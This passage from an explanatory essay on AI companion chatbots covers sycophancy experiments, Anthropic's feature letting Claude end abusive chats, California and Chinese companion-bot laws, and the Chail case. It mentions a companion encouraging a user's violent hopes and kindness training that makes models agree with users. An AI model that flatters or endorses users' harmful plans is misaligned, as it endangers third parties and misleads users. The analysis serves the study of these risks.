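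A better test would assign users of a real companion app to submissive, neutral, empathetic or assertive replies and count their insults over several months. It would also have to count the users who left, because a style of reply could seem to reduce abuse by driving abusive people to another app.

### Chatbots that can end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic let its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models end conversations with persistently abusive users in its consumer apps. The models were to do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation, or when the user asked them to. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare, which it considers highly uncertain.

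Before the release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never encounter the feature. Its announcement included no measurements of how real users reacted, and there seems to be no experiment on whether being cut off makes people less abusive.

Users can also get around the feature easily, by immediately starting a new conversation or by editing an earlier message and continuing from there. The interruption may give them a moment to calm down, but it may just as well annoy them.

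Ending the conversation would be a poor way to protect a third person. Someone like Chail would lose the only conversation in which he had revealed his plan and might still hear arguments against it. Anthropic told its models not to end conversations when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026, regulates companies that offer companion chatbots. The main duties are:

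- to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human
- to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services
- to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions for those minors
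- to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027

People harmed by a violation can sue, which could lead to large damages claims, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A later bill would widen the protections for minors, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services cover humanlike services more broadly. Five government agencies issued the measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launching it. They must do so again when it reaches one million registered users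 or 100,000 monthly active users, as Latham & Watkins explain in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures also limit how models may behave and make providers liable for violations. A draft that the government published for comment in December 2025 would have banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also have required that users be reminded to take a break after two hours of continuous use and that a human take over when a user threatened suicide.

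California's approach relies mainly on telling users that they are talking to an AI and on preventing self-harm. China's approach lets regulators examine a companion's design before people use it. That examination could measure how often the companion agrees with users who describe hurting someone, but only if regulators ask for it.

### Would different replies protect other people?

Reminding users that a companion is artificial is the easiest change to require, but it probably does little to protect other people. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an approving reply had about the same effect whether people thought it came from an AI or a human, even though they trusted it more when they thought it came from a human. Sarai told Chail plainly that it was a robot, and he still expected to join it after death. Reminders may work better for users who are not psychotic, and they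 may be worth having anyway because people should know what they are talking to.

Limiting claims of love would address a more specific danger. Chail told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". A companion that never said its love was real, and never agreed to a reunion in death, would have given that hope less support. But he might have kept that hope anyway, and a less beloved companion might not have been able to tell him that his purpose was to live. A sensible rule could allow affectionate language but forbid a companion from offering its love as a reward for harm or threatening that it will suffer if the user backs out. Claims of suffering might also discourage users from abusing the machine, but they would be deceptive if it feels nothing.

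There is better evidence for having a companion disagree warmly. In the experiment that varied wording, people were about as willing to make amends after warm disapproval as after neutral disapproval, so companies need not remove a companion's warmth to make it honest. The experiment also found borderline evidence that warm wording reduced the advantage in moral trust that approving replies had over disapproving ones. However, results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training a model to sound kind may also teach it to agree with users. Companies should therefore retest a companion's agreement with users after every change to its personality, including in conversations where the user is sad and wrong about somebody else.

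The largest gap in California's law is threats against other people, because the required protocol covers only suicide and self-harm. Under such a protocol, Chail's statement that he wanted to die should have led to a crisis referral, but his plan to kill the Queen would not have required one by itself. A companion told of such a plan should at least withhold approval and practical help, and talk about the person at risk. Refusing coldly and changing the subject might not change the user's plan.

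Whether the company should also alert the police is harder to decide. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning violence, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 110 harmless users for every dangerous one, many of them novelists, gamers or people venting after an argument. Trained staff could read the flagged conversations and call the police only when a user names a real target and has begun to prepare, as Chail had when he asked Sarai about going after his target early. But staff would then be reading some very private conversations, and users who knew this might stop confiding in the companion before it could dissuade them.
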